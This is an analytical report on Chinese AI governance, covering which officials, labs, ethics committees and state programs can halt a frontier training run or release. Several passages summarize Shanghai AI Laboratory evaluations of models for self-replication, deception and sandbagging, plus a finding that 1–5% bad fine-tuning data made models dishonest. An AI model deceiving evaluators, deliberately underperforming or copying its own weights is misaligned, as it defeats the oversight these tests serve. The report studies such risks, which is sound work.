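On 24 July 2026 the Shanghai committee of the Communist Party of China adopted a document on making the city a centre for AI development and governance. In its resolution, the committee called for better foundation models, more computing power, higher-quality data, better testing of AI systems and stronger safety supervision. It also resolved that the Party should lead the whole process and that the city should improve how it makes and carries out decisions about AI.

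The resolution binds Shanghai's Party organizations and the officials who belong to them, including those who decide on grants, land and access to public computing centres. It would affect the Shanghai AI Laboratory mainly through these officials. It does not name the lab, create a Party post inside it or give a date for reaching AGI.

Ding describes one instrument for this, a city-level leading group for the AI industry. Leading groups bring together senior officials from several departments so that one department cannot easily block another. Shanghai's group coordinates AI policy, assigns responsibilities to departments and districts, and checks that they follow through. It could, for example, settle a dispute over whether a public computing centre should serve the lab or a startup first. It would not need authority over the lab's director to do so, because the instruction would go to the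 computing centre.

In the same bulletin of the Communist Party of China, Zhao Caijing, also of the Shanghai academy, describes the document's safety provisions. The city wants more research on alignment, or making a system act as people intend. It also wants tests in controlled environments, different levels of supervision for different uses, and procedures for warnings and emergencies. Zhao sees testing as a way to identify risks and supervision as a way to deal with them, so a body that only runs tests would have to rely on a regulator to act on the results. Zhao does not identify an official or institute that could order a developer to stop training a model.

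In Fudan University's *After the Plenum* (2026), Gao Qiqi, a professor at the university, writes that the policy document gives equal weight to development and governance. But Gao also calls development the precondition for governance, and argues that China needs strong frontier models before it can cooperate effectively with American companies on governance. Officials who share this view would have a reason to keep a leading model on schedule even while they spend more on safety. This ranking is Gao's interpretation, though, and does not appear in the committee's resolution.

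On 25 August, a month after the meeting, Zhou gave the main report at a study session on AI held by the Shanghai committee of the Communist Party of China. Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary, chaired the session. Zhou discussed technical trends, scientific research, infrastructure and how to balance development with safety, and he made policy suggestions. Chen then told officials to speed up work on foundation models, safety technology and testing standards.

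Few AI researchers get to address the whole leadership of a city of about 25 million people, so the session shows that Zhou has access and that officials take his expertise seriously. But he attended as an invited expert, with no vote on city policy, and the chair summed up and issued the instructions. If the city and the lab disagreed about a training run, Zhou could probably get a hearing quickly, but he might still lose the argument.

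Shanghai's freedom to act is also limited. In its July resolution, the committee said it would act in line with unified national arrangements. If the central leadership set a different priority for the lab, the city's Party secretary would have to follow it or ask for a change through Party channels.

### BAAI's founders and leaders

The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government established the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) in November 2018 as part of a local AI plan, according to *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile from Stanford University's DigiChina project. Chen Jining, now Shanghai's Party secretary, was mayor of Beijing at the time. Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences backed the institute, as did the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi.

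A company described as a backer might have given money, lent engineers, joined the council or simply agreed to cooperate. DigiChina establishes that the government was to provide funding and data, but it does not break down the budget or list the council's members. The founding coalition therefore gives a reasonable idea of who had a voice in the early years, but not of how many votes anyone had.

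A president, whom some English sources call the dean, runs BAAI under a council with a separate chair. In 2019 the president was Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, and the council's chair was Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft.

Zhang opened BAAI's conference that October, according to 环球网's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, and Yin Yong, then a vice-mayor of Beijing, gave speeches. Officials from two city departments and two district governments also attended. The guest list is consistent with what is known about the founders and shows which officials were interested enough in BAAI to attend, but giving a speech there does not establish that an official supervised the institute.

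In early 2024, Wang Zhongyuan, an engineer who had worked at Facebook, Meituan and the video company Kuaishou, became president, and Huang moved up to chair the council. Since then someone from industry has run the institute and an academic has chaired its council, the reverse of the earlier arrangement.

Huang's move to chair of BAAI's council also matters because he is one of the few Party members on The Wire China's roster. He would be subject to Party discipline even if the institute's own Party organization had no say over research. But nothing public suggests that anyone has used Party discipline to change a decision at BAAI.

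Huang has described BAAI as having a good deal of scientific freedom. Under the Zhiyuan Scholars Plan, BAAI intended to support 300 leading AI researchers over three years with a stipend, research money and data. By January 2020 it had selected 47 established experts and 18 younger researchers. Only four of the 65 worked in the private sector, so nearly all had another employer in the university or state research system, with its own Party organization and rules.

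According to DigiChina, Huang said that these scholars could choose any AI project except those on a list of excluded subjects. BAAI did not publish the list, so only people who have seen it know whether it excludes military work, politically sensitive uses, dangerous experiments or something else. Beijing's research grants also give researchers freedom within limits set by the funder, but researchers can read the list of prohibited expenses and plan around it.

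Whoever writes such a list can rule out a whole line of research before anyone proposes it, without having to overrule a scientist in public. It is not clear whether the council, the president or a government department wrote the list, or whether it still exists. DigiChina describes it only in connection with the scholars, most of whom worked elsewhere, so BAAI's own employees may have had different rules.

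BAAI's leaders have some control over the institute's purpose. Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), a summary of a newspaper interview, reports that in May 2025 Huang described BAAI's task as doing what universities cannot do and companies do not want to do. He called the companies that have come out of BAAI a by-product. Tang Jie, who led its open data centre in the early years, also helped found Zhipu. Staff who dislike a decision can leave for such a company more easily than they can overturn the decision, and managers who want to keep them have to take that into account.

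### Which facts are on record

In the table, "documented" means the point rests on a named source or on an institute's publicly known leadership, and "inferred" means it follows from general rules or from similar bodies. "Open" means a registration record, a charter or an appointment notice is needed to settle the question.

| Question | Shanghai AI Laboratory | BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Documented: new-type R&D institution | Inferred: new-type R&D institution |
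| Registered legal form | Open | Open, though many accounts call it a nonprofit |
| Founders | Inferred: the Shanghai government, perhaps with others | Documented: the science ministry and the Beijing government |
| Supervising unit | Open | Open |
| Council | Open | Documented: Zhang Hongjiang as chair in 2019, Huang Tiejun from 2024. Open: other members |
| Head | Documented: Zhou Bowen, since 2024 | Documented: Wang Zhongyuan, since 2024 |
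| Who appoints the head | Open | Open |
| Money | Inferred: largely public | Documented: government funding. Open: the companies' share |
| Party organization | Inferred: a branch or committee exists | Inferred: a branch or committee exists |
| Party secretary | Open | Open |

It is fairly safe to infer that both institutes have Party organizations, because the Communist Party of China's three-member rule covers research institutes. The size of such an organization would be a poor indicator of its authority, which depends on the institute's legal form and leadership model.

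The most valuable missing fact is how the two institutes are registered. If the Shanghai lab is a municipal public institution, the 2022 regulations make it very likely that the city's Party organization department helps choose its director. It would then matter whether the lab is director-led or committee-led. If BAAI is a nonprofit, its council probably appoints the president, and the central questions are who chooses the council and whether the supervising unit must approve the choice.

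In either case a formal appointment can hide an informal one. A council may unanimously elect a candidate whom city officials proposed beforehand, and its minutes would show only the vote. The clearest evidence of who decides would be a case in which the council and the officials wanted different people. Neither institute has had such a dispute in public, which could mean that the council and the officials work well together or that nobody on the council thinks it worthwhile to resist.

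Knowing who the Party secretary is would also help. If Zhou or Wang also held that post, one person would run both Party work and research, and disagreements between the two roles would rarely be visible. If a city official held it, the secretary would have a separate channel to the city's Party committee. A senior scientist serving as deputy director would have the same channel as secretary, but would probably also have a stake in the lab's research.

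### Comparison with other institutes

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which Gao Wen directs, shows why the level of government matters as well as the legal form. Assuming the lab is a public institution, the Party's 2022 regulations on leaders apply directly if Guangdong province or one of its departments is in charge, but not if the city of Shenzhen is, because Shenzhen ranks below a province. Local rules may be much the same, however, and a national body could have its own arrangements. The office with the power to replace Gao would be different in each case.

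Zhu Songchun, the founding director of the Beijing Institute for General AI, is a scientist who returned from the United States in 2020. The institute is also a new-type R&D institution. If it registered as a nonprofit, Zhu's formal authority would come from its charter and council, and a Party secretary there would have no general right to decide research questions. Zhu's prominence may protect him further, since the institute is built around his approach to AGI and would lose much of its purpose if he left.

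The supervising unit is easiest to identify at a smaller body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which describes itself as a new-type R&D institution supervised by the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. The institute's head, Zeng Yi, previously led BAAI's ethics and safety centre. The bureau's main job is to promote local industry, including the AI companies whose products the institute may examine. If the institute found a serious fault in a leading Beijing company's model, the bureau would have to weigh that finding against its own targets for the industry.

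## What AI safety researchers in China can decide today

Safety researchers in China can publish their findings, test models and advise officials, and several have excellent access to senior officials. They have also drafted thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release. But developers decide whether to apply those thresholds, and there is no public evidence that a safety researcher at a leading lab can stop a training run if managers want it to continue. Ethics review committees are a partial exception because they can formally reject a research project or halt one already under way, although the developer normally chooses their members.

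### Five kinds of authority

A researcher who finds something alarming in a model usually needs someone else to act on it. The kinds of authority a researcher can hold differ mainly in how much they depend on that person.

Publishing is the weakest option, because it leaves the response to whoever reads the paper. Advising is somewhat stronger, since the finding reaches an official with legal powers, but the official can ignore it. Testing is more useful before a model's release, while the developer still has time to fix any problem the researcher finds. After release, the researcher may only be able to warn users.

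Setting a threshold means deciding in advance which test result should trigger a response. This makes a bad result harder to explain away, if someone has to respect the threshold. The strongest authority is the power to halt or delay training or release.

| Authority | Who has it in China | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing-AISI | Nobody has to respond |
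| Advising | Senior scientists such as Zhou Bowen and Zeng Yi | Officials can ignore the advice |
| Testing | The Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing-AISI and other evaluators | No known right to see a company's model before release |
| Setting a threshold | The Shanghai AI Laboratory with Concordia AI; standards committees | Voluntary unless a regulator enforces it |
| Stopping training or release | Heads of labs, regulators for public release and, on paper, ethics committees | Safety researchers hold this power only if they also hold one of these posts |

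One person can have several kinds of authority. Zhou, for example, can presumably pause an ordinary training run at the Shanghai lab, but that power comes from being its director. A safety researcher who persuades a director to pause has influence, which could disappear when the lab gets a new director.

Chinese researchers are well represented in international work on safety. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a set of global research priorities that followed a meeting in May. Five of the 14 steering committee members work for organizations in China: Zhou, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. All five contributed as individuals, so Zhou's support for a research priority does not commit the Shanghai lab to anything.

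### Red, yellow and green zones

The most developed Chinese thresholds are in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in 2025. Its red lines are outcomes developers should treat as intolerable, and its yellow lines are early warnings that a model is approaching one. The idea goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous safety checks above it. That proposal was meant to extend existing policies such as Anthropic's.

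The lines divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

Evaluators consider what a model can do, where people will use it, and who or what might cause harm. The same hacking ability could therefore be more worrying in a model anyone can download than in one whose developer can watch for abuse and close accounts.

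Shanghai AI Lab's first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers 18 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and five Western developers, all available by 10 July 2025. In the hacking tests, a model had to break into servers and find a hidden piece of text. In the self-replication tests, it had to copy its own weights and software to another machine without human help. The deception tests checked whether a model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure and whether it would deliberately do badly in an evaluation (sandbagging).

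| Risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

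None of the 18 models crossed a red line, but that is only mildly reassuring now because they are all well behind current models. Shanghai AI Lab also found that newer models tended to have lower safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), completed in February, updates five of the seven risk areas and tests 13 newer models. Eight are Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. One experiment found that models could become dishonest across different subjects when only 1–5% of the data in a further round of training was bad. Another found that reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection when they changed their own memory and tools as they worked.

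Liu and colleagues also propose remedies, including a training method that reduced by up to 62% how far manipulation shifted a model's opinions. Developers could adopt it immediately, but the lab cannot require them to.

All eight Chinese models in the 2025 tests had downloadable weights, as did six of the eight in the 2026 tests. The other two, from Alibaba and ByteDance, were already on the market. The lab could therefore test its competitors' models without their permission, but its testing authority began only after release, when nobody could recall any published weights.

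Neither list includes any of the Shanghai lab's own models, such as its well-known InternLM family. The lab can examine those models during training, so publishing their results would be a much better test of whether it respects its own red lines.

The zones would also give limited support to researchers who discovered that a model was hiding its abilities. In the 2025 tests, some reasoning models showed enough signs of deception to fall in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release but not a halt to training. To halt training, the researchers would have to argue that the model had crossed a red line, probably with managers who had good reasons to disagree.

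### Who acts on a red result?

The Shanghai lab and Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), version 2.0's section on internal governance concentrates on the developer's own risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. The organization that trained a model is therefore expected to suspend it. A committee with independent members and a clear mandate might manage this, but one that reports to the head of the model team would probably struggle.

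Tse and colleagues wrote their framework as a companion for models with downloadable weights. Concordia AI developed it with Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and published it in November 2026. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends or postpones its release and re-evaluates the model. This rule applies to release, so a developer could follow it while continuing to train the model.

The thresholds for these models need to be lower because users can remove the safeguards. Some methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Developers should therefore assess what a skilled, well-funded user could get out of the model, not just how the released version behaves.

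Developers should also compare a model with what is already available. If it only reproduces abilities that people can get cheaply elsewhere, releasing it adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single model, but a lab a few months behind the American leaders could use it to justify almost every release. Tse and colleagues recognize part of the problem, warning that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable.

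Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the best evidence so far of a Chinese company holding back a model for safety reasons. The company cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through its paid interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

This was a real restriction, since a company that wants developers to adopt its model has a commercial reason to publish the weights immediately. But the company chose the procedure and eventually released the model in full. The case would be stronger evidence of a safety team's power if the public knew who could have refused the release and whether a bad test result would have stopped it.

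Few Chinese developers have made comparable promises about their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluation organization METR, lists 12 companies that have published such policies. The list includes Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but no company based in mainland China. It predates the framework that Z.AI helped write, but that framework offers guidance for developers in general and does not bind Z.AI.

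### Ethics review committees

China's national rules on research ethics go further than the voluntary frameworks. Trial measures in force since December 2023 apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organization that works on AI must set up an ethics review committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

The organization chooses the committee's members and must appoint at least seven. They include specialists in the relevant science, ethics and law, and at least one person from outside the organization. The organization also has to provide the committee with staff and money and protect its independence.

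Researchers apply to the committee before starting a project. It can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Approval requires two-thirds of the members present, so three members can block a project if all seven attend. The committee also reviews approved projects, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. If a lab put a large training run through this process, the committee would formally have the power to stop it.

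A researcher who disagrees with the decision can appeal in writing, but the appeal goes back to the same committee. The procedure is designed for applicants whose projects have had problems. A safety researcher who thinks the committee was too lenient would have to either persuade it to reconsider or report the matter to the authorities.

Some projects need a second review by outside experts, organized by a local government or the ministry responsible for the industry. The national list of such projects includes AI models that can mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The organization running the project must follow the experts' conclusion, but it can skip this review if regulators already check ethics when they approve the product.

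The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published separate draft rules for AI in August 2025. The draft kept ethics committees inside research organizations but also let those organizations commission reviews from an outside ethics service centre. Outside review would help startups that lack the staff for a proper committee. It would also put some distance between the reviewers and the model team, although the developer would still be the client.

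These committees are promising mainly because the rules already let them stop projects. They have two serious weaknesses as a check on advanced AI. First, the developer initially judges whether a project is ethically sensitive, so a training run might never reach the committee. Second, the rules don't reserve a seat for someone who understands loss of control, so a committee could meet every requirement with the lab's own engineers, a lawyer and an ethicist who mostly works on patient consent. There is no well-known case of such a committee in China halting the training of a large language model.

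### Beijing-AISI and the national association

Zeng Yi's institute, Beijing-AISI, mostly tests models and advises. Its researchers led *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for advanced AI risks. Many of them also belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its university, and the institute works with Peking University, Tsinghua and several companies. It can therefore draw on much more expertise than its own staff has.

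Zeng's group pays more attention than most to extreme risks. Its tests extend to agents that act on their own, robots, AI used in scientific research, and catastrophic or even existential dangers, according to Graylin and colleagues. A developer can use the tests to find problems before release, but it can also ignore them or keep the results private.

Zeng also co-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the option to shut the system down. Test results could justify postponing deployment.

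Its advice on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) goes further, urging caution in research and development as well as deployment until developers have established adequate safety and control. This advice would cover a training run inside a lab, which China's registration rules for public AI services do not cover.

People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed text or comments to the report, so its advice reached some of the companies that would have to follow it. The companies did not necessarily agree to follow it, since the World Internet Conference states that the conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country. The report also sets no numerical thresholds for deciding which risks are urgent or severe.

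The same study compared how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what systems may do and controlling deployment. Many of these countries therefore have only a weak link between finding a danger and stopping a system, so the problem is only partly specific to China.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which mainly represents the country abroad, has even less direct authority over developers. Graylin and colleagues describe it as a network of organizations. Its members can share methods and agree on what to tell officials, but membership does not give researchers at one organization the right to inspect another's models.

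Paul Triolo, a contributor to the same collection, argues that the Chinese government chose this distributed approach deliberately. China often governs important technologies through overlapping bodies that combine research, industrial policy and standards. In AI safety, Triolo sees Shanghai building much of the technical infrastructure for testing while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why.

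Specialization probably improves the research, but it could also leave several organizations aware of a danger without making any of them responsible for stopping it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the obvious candidate for more responsibility, but Triolo finds little public evidence that it has a legal right to test unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu. Nor is there much evidence that its findings automatically affect whether a regulator approves a model.

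### Zhou Bowen as developer and safety advocate

Zhou Bowen wants Chinese companies to stop treating AI safety as an afterthought. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that he argued in *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of the country's internet regulator, that companies build models first and add safety guardrails later.

The criticism is more pointed than the usual call for balanced development, and the magazine reaches the officials who decide whether companies can launch their models. The article's publication there also suggests that the regulator was comfortable with a leading scientist criticizing the industry, although allowing criticism is a much smaller step than changing the rules.

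Zhou can influence those rules more directly. According to TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026), he chairs a working group on AI risks at TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The group started in March 2026 and builds on the Shanghai lab's evaluations and risk framework. TC260 has published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, dated September 2026.

This is probably the most plausible way for a safety researcher's threshold to become binding. Companies already have to meet content standards before launching a public chatbot. If the regulator treated a standard on dangerous abilities the same way, failing it could keep a model off the market. Zhou's group could draft the threshold, but the regulator would decide whether to enforce it. A rule about public launches also wouldn't restrict internal training.

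Zhou told TIME that safety is "not a brake on AI innovation" and called it part of the infrastructure that lets innovation reach the real world. This is consistent with his criticism of companies. If they build safety in from the start, they should less often have to choose between a dangerous release and an expensive delay.

It doesn't settle what should happen when a nearly finished model fails a test anyway. The Shanghai lab's guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety and capability should advance together, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. Taken literally, this would require a lab to slow down whenever safety fell behind. "Not a brake" suggests that it shouldn't, at least in tone, and Zhou would have to choose between the two if his lab's best model fell well below the line.

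That choice would be awkward because Zhou runs an organization that trains advanced models and also leads efforts to evaluate them. Doing both has advantages, though. People who build large models know how to examine saved versions from different stages of training and the activity inside a network, which outside testers often cannot see. They are also more likely to notice when a developer has tuned a model to do well on a particular test.

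The disadvantage is a conflict of interest, because the Shanghai lab competes for prestige, staff and computing power with some of the organizations it evaluates. A harsh result for a rival could look self-interested, and a mild result for its own model would convince few people. Publishing the tests so that others can repeat them helps with both problems. It helps less with a decision to stop a training run, because outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they don't have access to.

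### What labs and regulators care about now

Researchers would need less formal authority if AI company managers already wanted to find and fix serious dangers. Conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 suggest that most do not yet. Graylin and colleagues report that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that developers find the existing rules burdensome. The risk of losing control of an AI system was largely absent from the labs' priorities.

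Several people at the conference argued that American limits on chip exports leave labs with less computing power for safety tests and make them more likely to cut corners. The argument has some merit, because a lab with few processors has to choose between running another evaluation and training the next model, but it is also convenient for companies that want more chips. More processors would not guarantee more testing, since managers could use them all for training.

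Regulators also had different priorities from the safety researchers. Contacts close to the regulatory system told Alvin Wang Graylin that safety in practice meant security and control of information, and that regulators paid relatively little attention to the misuse of AI for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Graylin expects foreign proposals about loss of control to gain little support, but thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI might gain more.

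Triolo left the same conference more optimistic. He saw researchers, standards bodies and major developers meeting in technical workshops and policy discussions, and concluded that official thinking had begun to move beyond public order and social stability. His conclusion fits how Sheehan and Singer interpreted the 2025 national guidance.

The two impressions are compatible. Graylin was mainly describing what labs and regulators do now, while Triolo was describing how the community of evaluators is growing. Graylin's account is more relevant to a researcher with an alarming result this year. A lab that sees safety as compliance will mostly run the tests that regulators require, and those tests still largely check what a chatbot says.

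Outside evaluation could change this fairly quickly if officials gave one of the new bodies the right to see models before release. Several people at the conference told Graylin, without being asked, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors have agreed rights of access, which China's AI evaluators lack.

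## Who commands when the state mobilizes a technical program

Today, a safety researcher who wants to delay a model has to persuade a manager or, before a public launch, a regulator. If the state had assigned the model as a national task, a ministry would also be responsible for delivering it on time. China has run technical programs this way since the 1950s. In the best-known ones, national leaders set the deadlines, and engineers could slow the work only if those leaders wanted to hear about problems.

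### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in March 2023, would be the obvious body to lead a mobilized AI program. Under the official *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, the commission chooses national research tasks and major projects, coordinates the national laboratories, and links military with civilian research. According to gov.cn, the government's website, Xiao Jie, who presented the reform to lawmakers, said that China needed smoother leadership of science because of international competition and foreign containment.

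Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science, chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, saw the choice as a sign that Xi Jinping was delegating more power. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, puts more weight on Ding's background. He is the only trained engineer on the Politburo Standing Committee and spent nearly two decades as a materials researcher and science administrator. Both explanations could be right. Ding still held the post in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026).

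The commission has no large staff of its own, and under the reform plan the Ministry of Science and Technology does its daily work. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), an analysis from a think tank on China's economy, explains that this strengthens the ministry because other agencies will now treat its instructions as coming from the Standing Committee. Earlier coordinating groups had to persuade agencies of roughly equal rank to cooperate.

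The science ministry gave up many of its responsibilities in return. People's Daily, the Communist Party of China's newspaper, listed the changes in March 2023. Planning for high-tech industry went to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and agricultural research policy went to the agriculture ministry. The science ministry kept the national laboratories and the largest research projects. It therefore plans and checks research programs, while other ministries run many of them. The natural resources ministry, for example, runs its research programs under the leadership of the party's science commission and has overall responsibility for their results.

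Little is public about how the commission handles AI. Goodrich found signs that it met about once a quarter and had approved a national project on deep-earth exploration, but as of September 2024 almost no public references connected it to AI or semiconductors. Goodrich thinks it was almost certainly active on both in private. That is likely, but it doesn't tell us whether the commission has ever instructed a company such as DeepSeek.

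The commission's main tool is public research money, which matters much more to a university than to a leading AI startup. *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2022 call for proposals for a national AI project, offered about 472 million yuan for 16 research tasks. DeepSeek raised more than 300 times as much in 2026. To direct a company with that much private capital, the commission would probably have to work through other bodies that control chips, electricity or licences. MacroPolo doubts that all the institutions involved will follow the commission's priorities, even though the commission has more power than its predecessors.

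The 2023 reform also changed the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission from a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council into an expert committee under the science commission's leadership. An ethics expert with a serious objection to a national project might therefore reach the project's most senior leaders quickly, but those leaders chose the project, and the expert has no separate body to appeal to.

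### Open bidding and the promise to deliver

Chinese officials call their approach to such programs the "new whole-nation system". Under the whole-nation system, China directs state bodies, institutes and firms toward one national technical goal. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, the system is "new" because it adds market competition and gives a larger role to firms, which are supposed to help shape national strategy as well as carry it out. Naughton et al. (2023) describe organized consortia that manage everything from the scientific problem to production, sales and military use, with support and guidance from the science ministry. In July 2026 Ding again called for using the system to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of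 sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

Open bidding is one of the main ways to bring companies into this system. A government body publishes a list of technical problems and invites teams to compete to solve them. The Chinese name, *jiebang guashuai*, roughly means taking down a posted notice and assuming command. Draft rules for Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Beijing, open such projects to teams regardless of seniority. Shanghai's science commission requires technical targets to be clear, objective and verifiable.

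A list from 2025, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), gives 53 specific AI tasks with targets for 2027. They include:

- a training chip with at least 90% of the half-precision computing performance of advanced foreign chips
- an operating system for clusters of 100,000 processors that can train models with more than a trillion parameters
- a model that reasons at expert level in mathematical proof, science and logic, with accuracy among the best in the world
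- a tool that finds weaknesses in AI models and cuts the success rate of unfamiliar attacks by at least 80%
- a platform for safety evaluation that covers at least ten kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)

The targets for the reasoning model cover accuracy and efficiency but not safety. Safety tools are separate tasks that other teams may win, and they mostly concern attacks and data leaks. A team could therefore deliver the reasoning model on time and meet every target without checking whether it hides its abilities. Officials could fix this fairly easily by adding a safety test to the model's own task.

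Seven government departments launched another round in July 2026, Ma (2026) reported in *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Shortlisted teams have at most two years to finish, and outside evaluators then choose the winners. This competition rewards good work but also discourages caution, since a team that stops to investigate a strange result may lose to one that carries on.

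The signed promise to deliver is called a *junlingzhuang*, an old military term for a commander's written pledge to accept punishment for failure. In its 2021 calls for open bidding, the National Key R&D Program, which funds much of China's applied research, required winning teams to sign a *junlingzhuang* that fixed milestones, payments, rewards and penalties. In principle the project leader could not resign or move to another job before the work was finished. If a team failed because it had not tried hard enough, officials could punish it and record the failure in its research integrity file.

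In March 2024 the science and finance ministries revised the program's rules to carry out decisions of the Communist Party of China and the State Council. The revised rules do not use the military term, but they still require a signed task contract and milestone checks. They assign the main decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to start a program | The science ministry proposes it, and higher authorities approve |
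| Which team gets a project | The lead ministry, after expert review |
| Whether a project can change substantially | The lead ministry, with the agency that manages the project |
| Whether to end a whole program early | Higher authorities, after the lead ministry applies and the science and finance ministries review the case |
| Whether a finished project passes | The lead ministry |

Suppose a company has contracted to deliver a model in December, and in October its testers ask for three more months. If the delay counts as a major change, the company needs the lead ministry's approval. The rules do not list acceptable reasons for a delay. If a project ends early without a proper reason, officials have to investigate and hold people responsible at each level. A serious safety problem ought to be a proper reason, especially since the rules also require supervision of research ethics, but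 the officials who would decide whether it is one also have to answer for the program's results.

Payment adds to the pressure. The program can release money milestone by milestone. An open-bidding scheme from Shenzhen's defence industry office, which covers AI and pays up to 30 million yuan per project, also pays this way. A small company could run short of cash during a pause. Losing 30 million yuan would matter little to DeepSeek, however, and no company has to bid.

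Some state research works differently. *China steps up frontier science push with new program* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences started a program in September 2026 on questions such as dark matter and synthetic cells. The program will test evaluation methods with fewer preset targets, less interference and more room to fail. Those methods would suit much AI safety research better than a contract with a delivery date. But the science ministry lists AI among its research priorities for 2026–30, so the state could use either approach for AI.

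### The bomb, the satellite and two lines of command

The main precedent for a mobilized program is China's "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) describes it as the Cold War effort that produced the country's atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and first satellite. In 1962 the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry proposed testing an atomic bomb in 1964 or, at the latest, the first half of 1965. It could not do this alone because it needed instruments, chemicals, metals and transport from other ministries that had their own plans to meet.

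The solution was a central special commission, which Mao Zedong approved in November 1962. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and its other 14 members were seven vice-premiers and seven officials of about ministerial rank. If a factory was late with a part, the commission could settle the matter at once, because its members already commanded almost every ministry involved. It later took on missiles and satellites as well.

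The missile and space programs had two separate lines of command. An administrative commander was responsible for staff, money, supplies and the schedule, while a chief designer oversaw the technical plan and settled technical disputes between teams. The missile academy strengthened the designers' authority in late 1962, several months after the first missile it had designed itself crashed about a minute after launch.

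This arrangement gave engineers some protection. A commander who wanted to skip a test had to deal with a designer responsible for making the missile work. But the two did not have equal power on every question, since the commander controlled the resources and both answered to the same political leaders. Evan Feigenbaum, in *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003), argues that scientists in the weapons programs had unusual freedom to debate technical choices and work across bureaucratic boundaries. They had this freedom because the leaders badly wanted the weapons.

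Several people had a say in whether and when to hold the first atomic test. Scientists and engineers had to establish that the device would work. In September 1964 the special commission considered whether to test that autumn or wait, partly because the United States might attack China's nuclear sites. Zhou took the question to Mao and other top leaders, who chose to go ahead. Zhang Aiping, the general in charge at the test site, then proposed a time based on the weather, Zhou approved it, and the test took place on 16 October.

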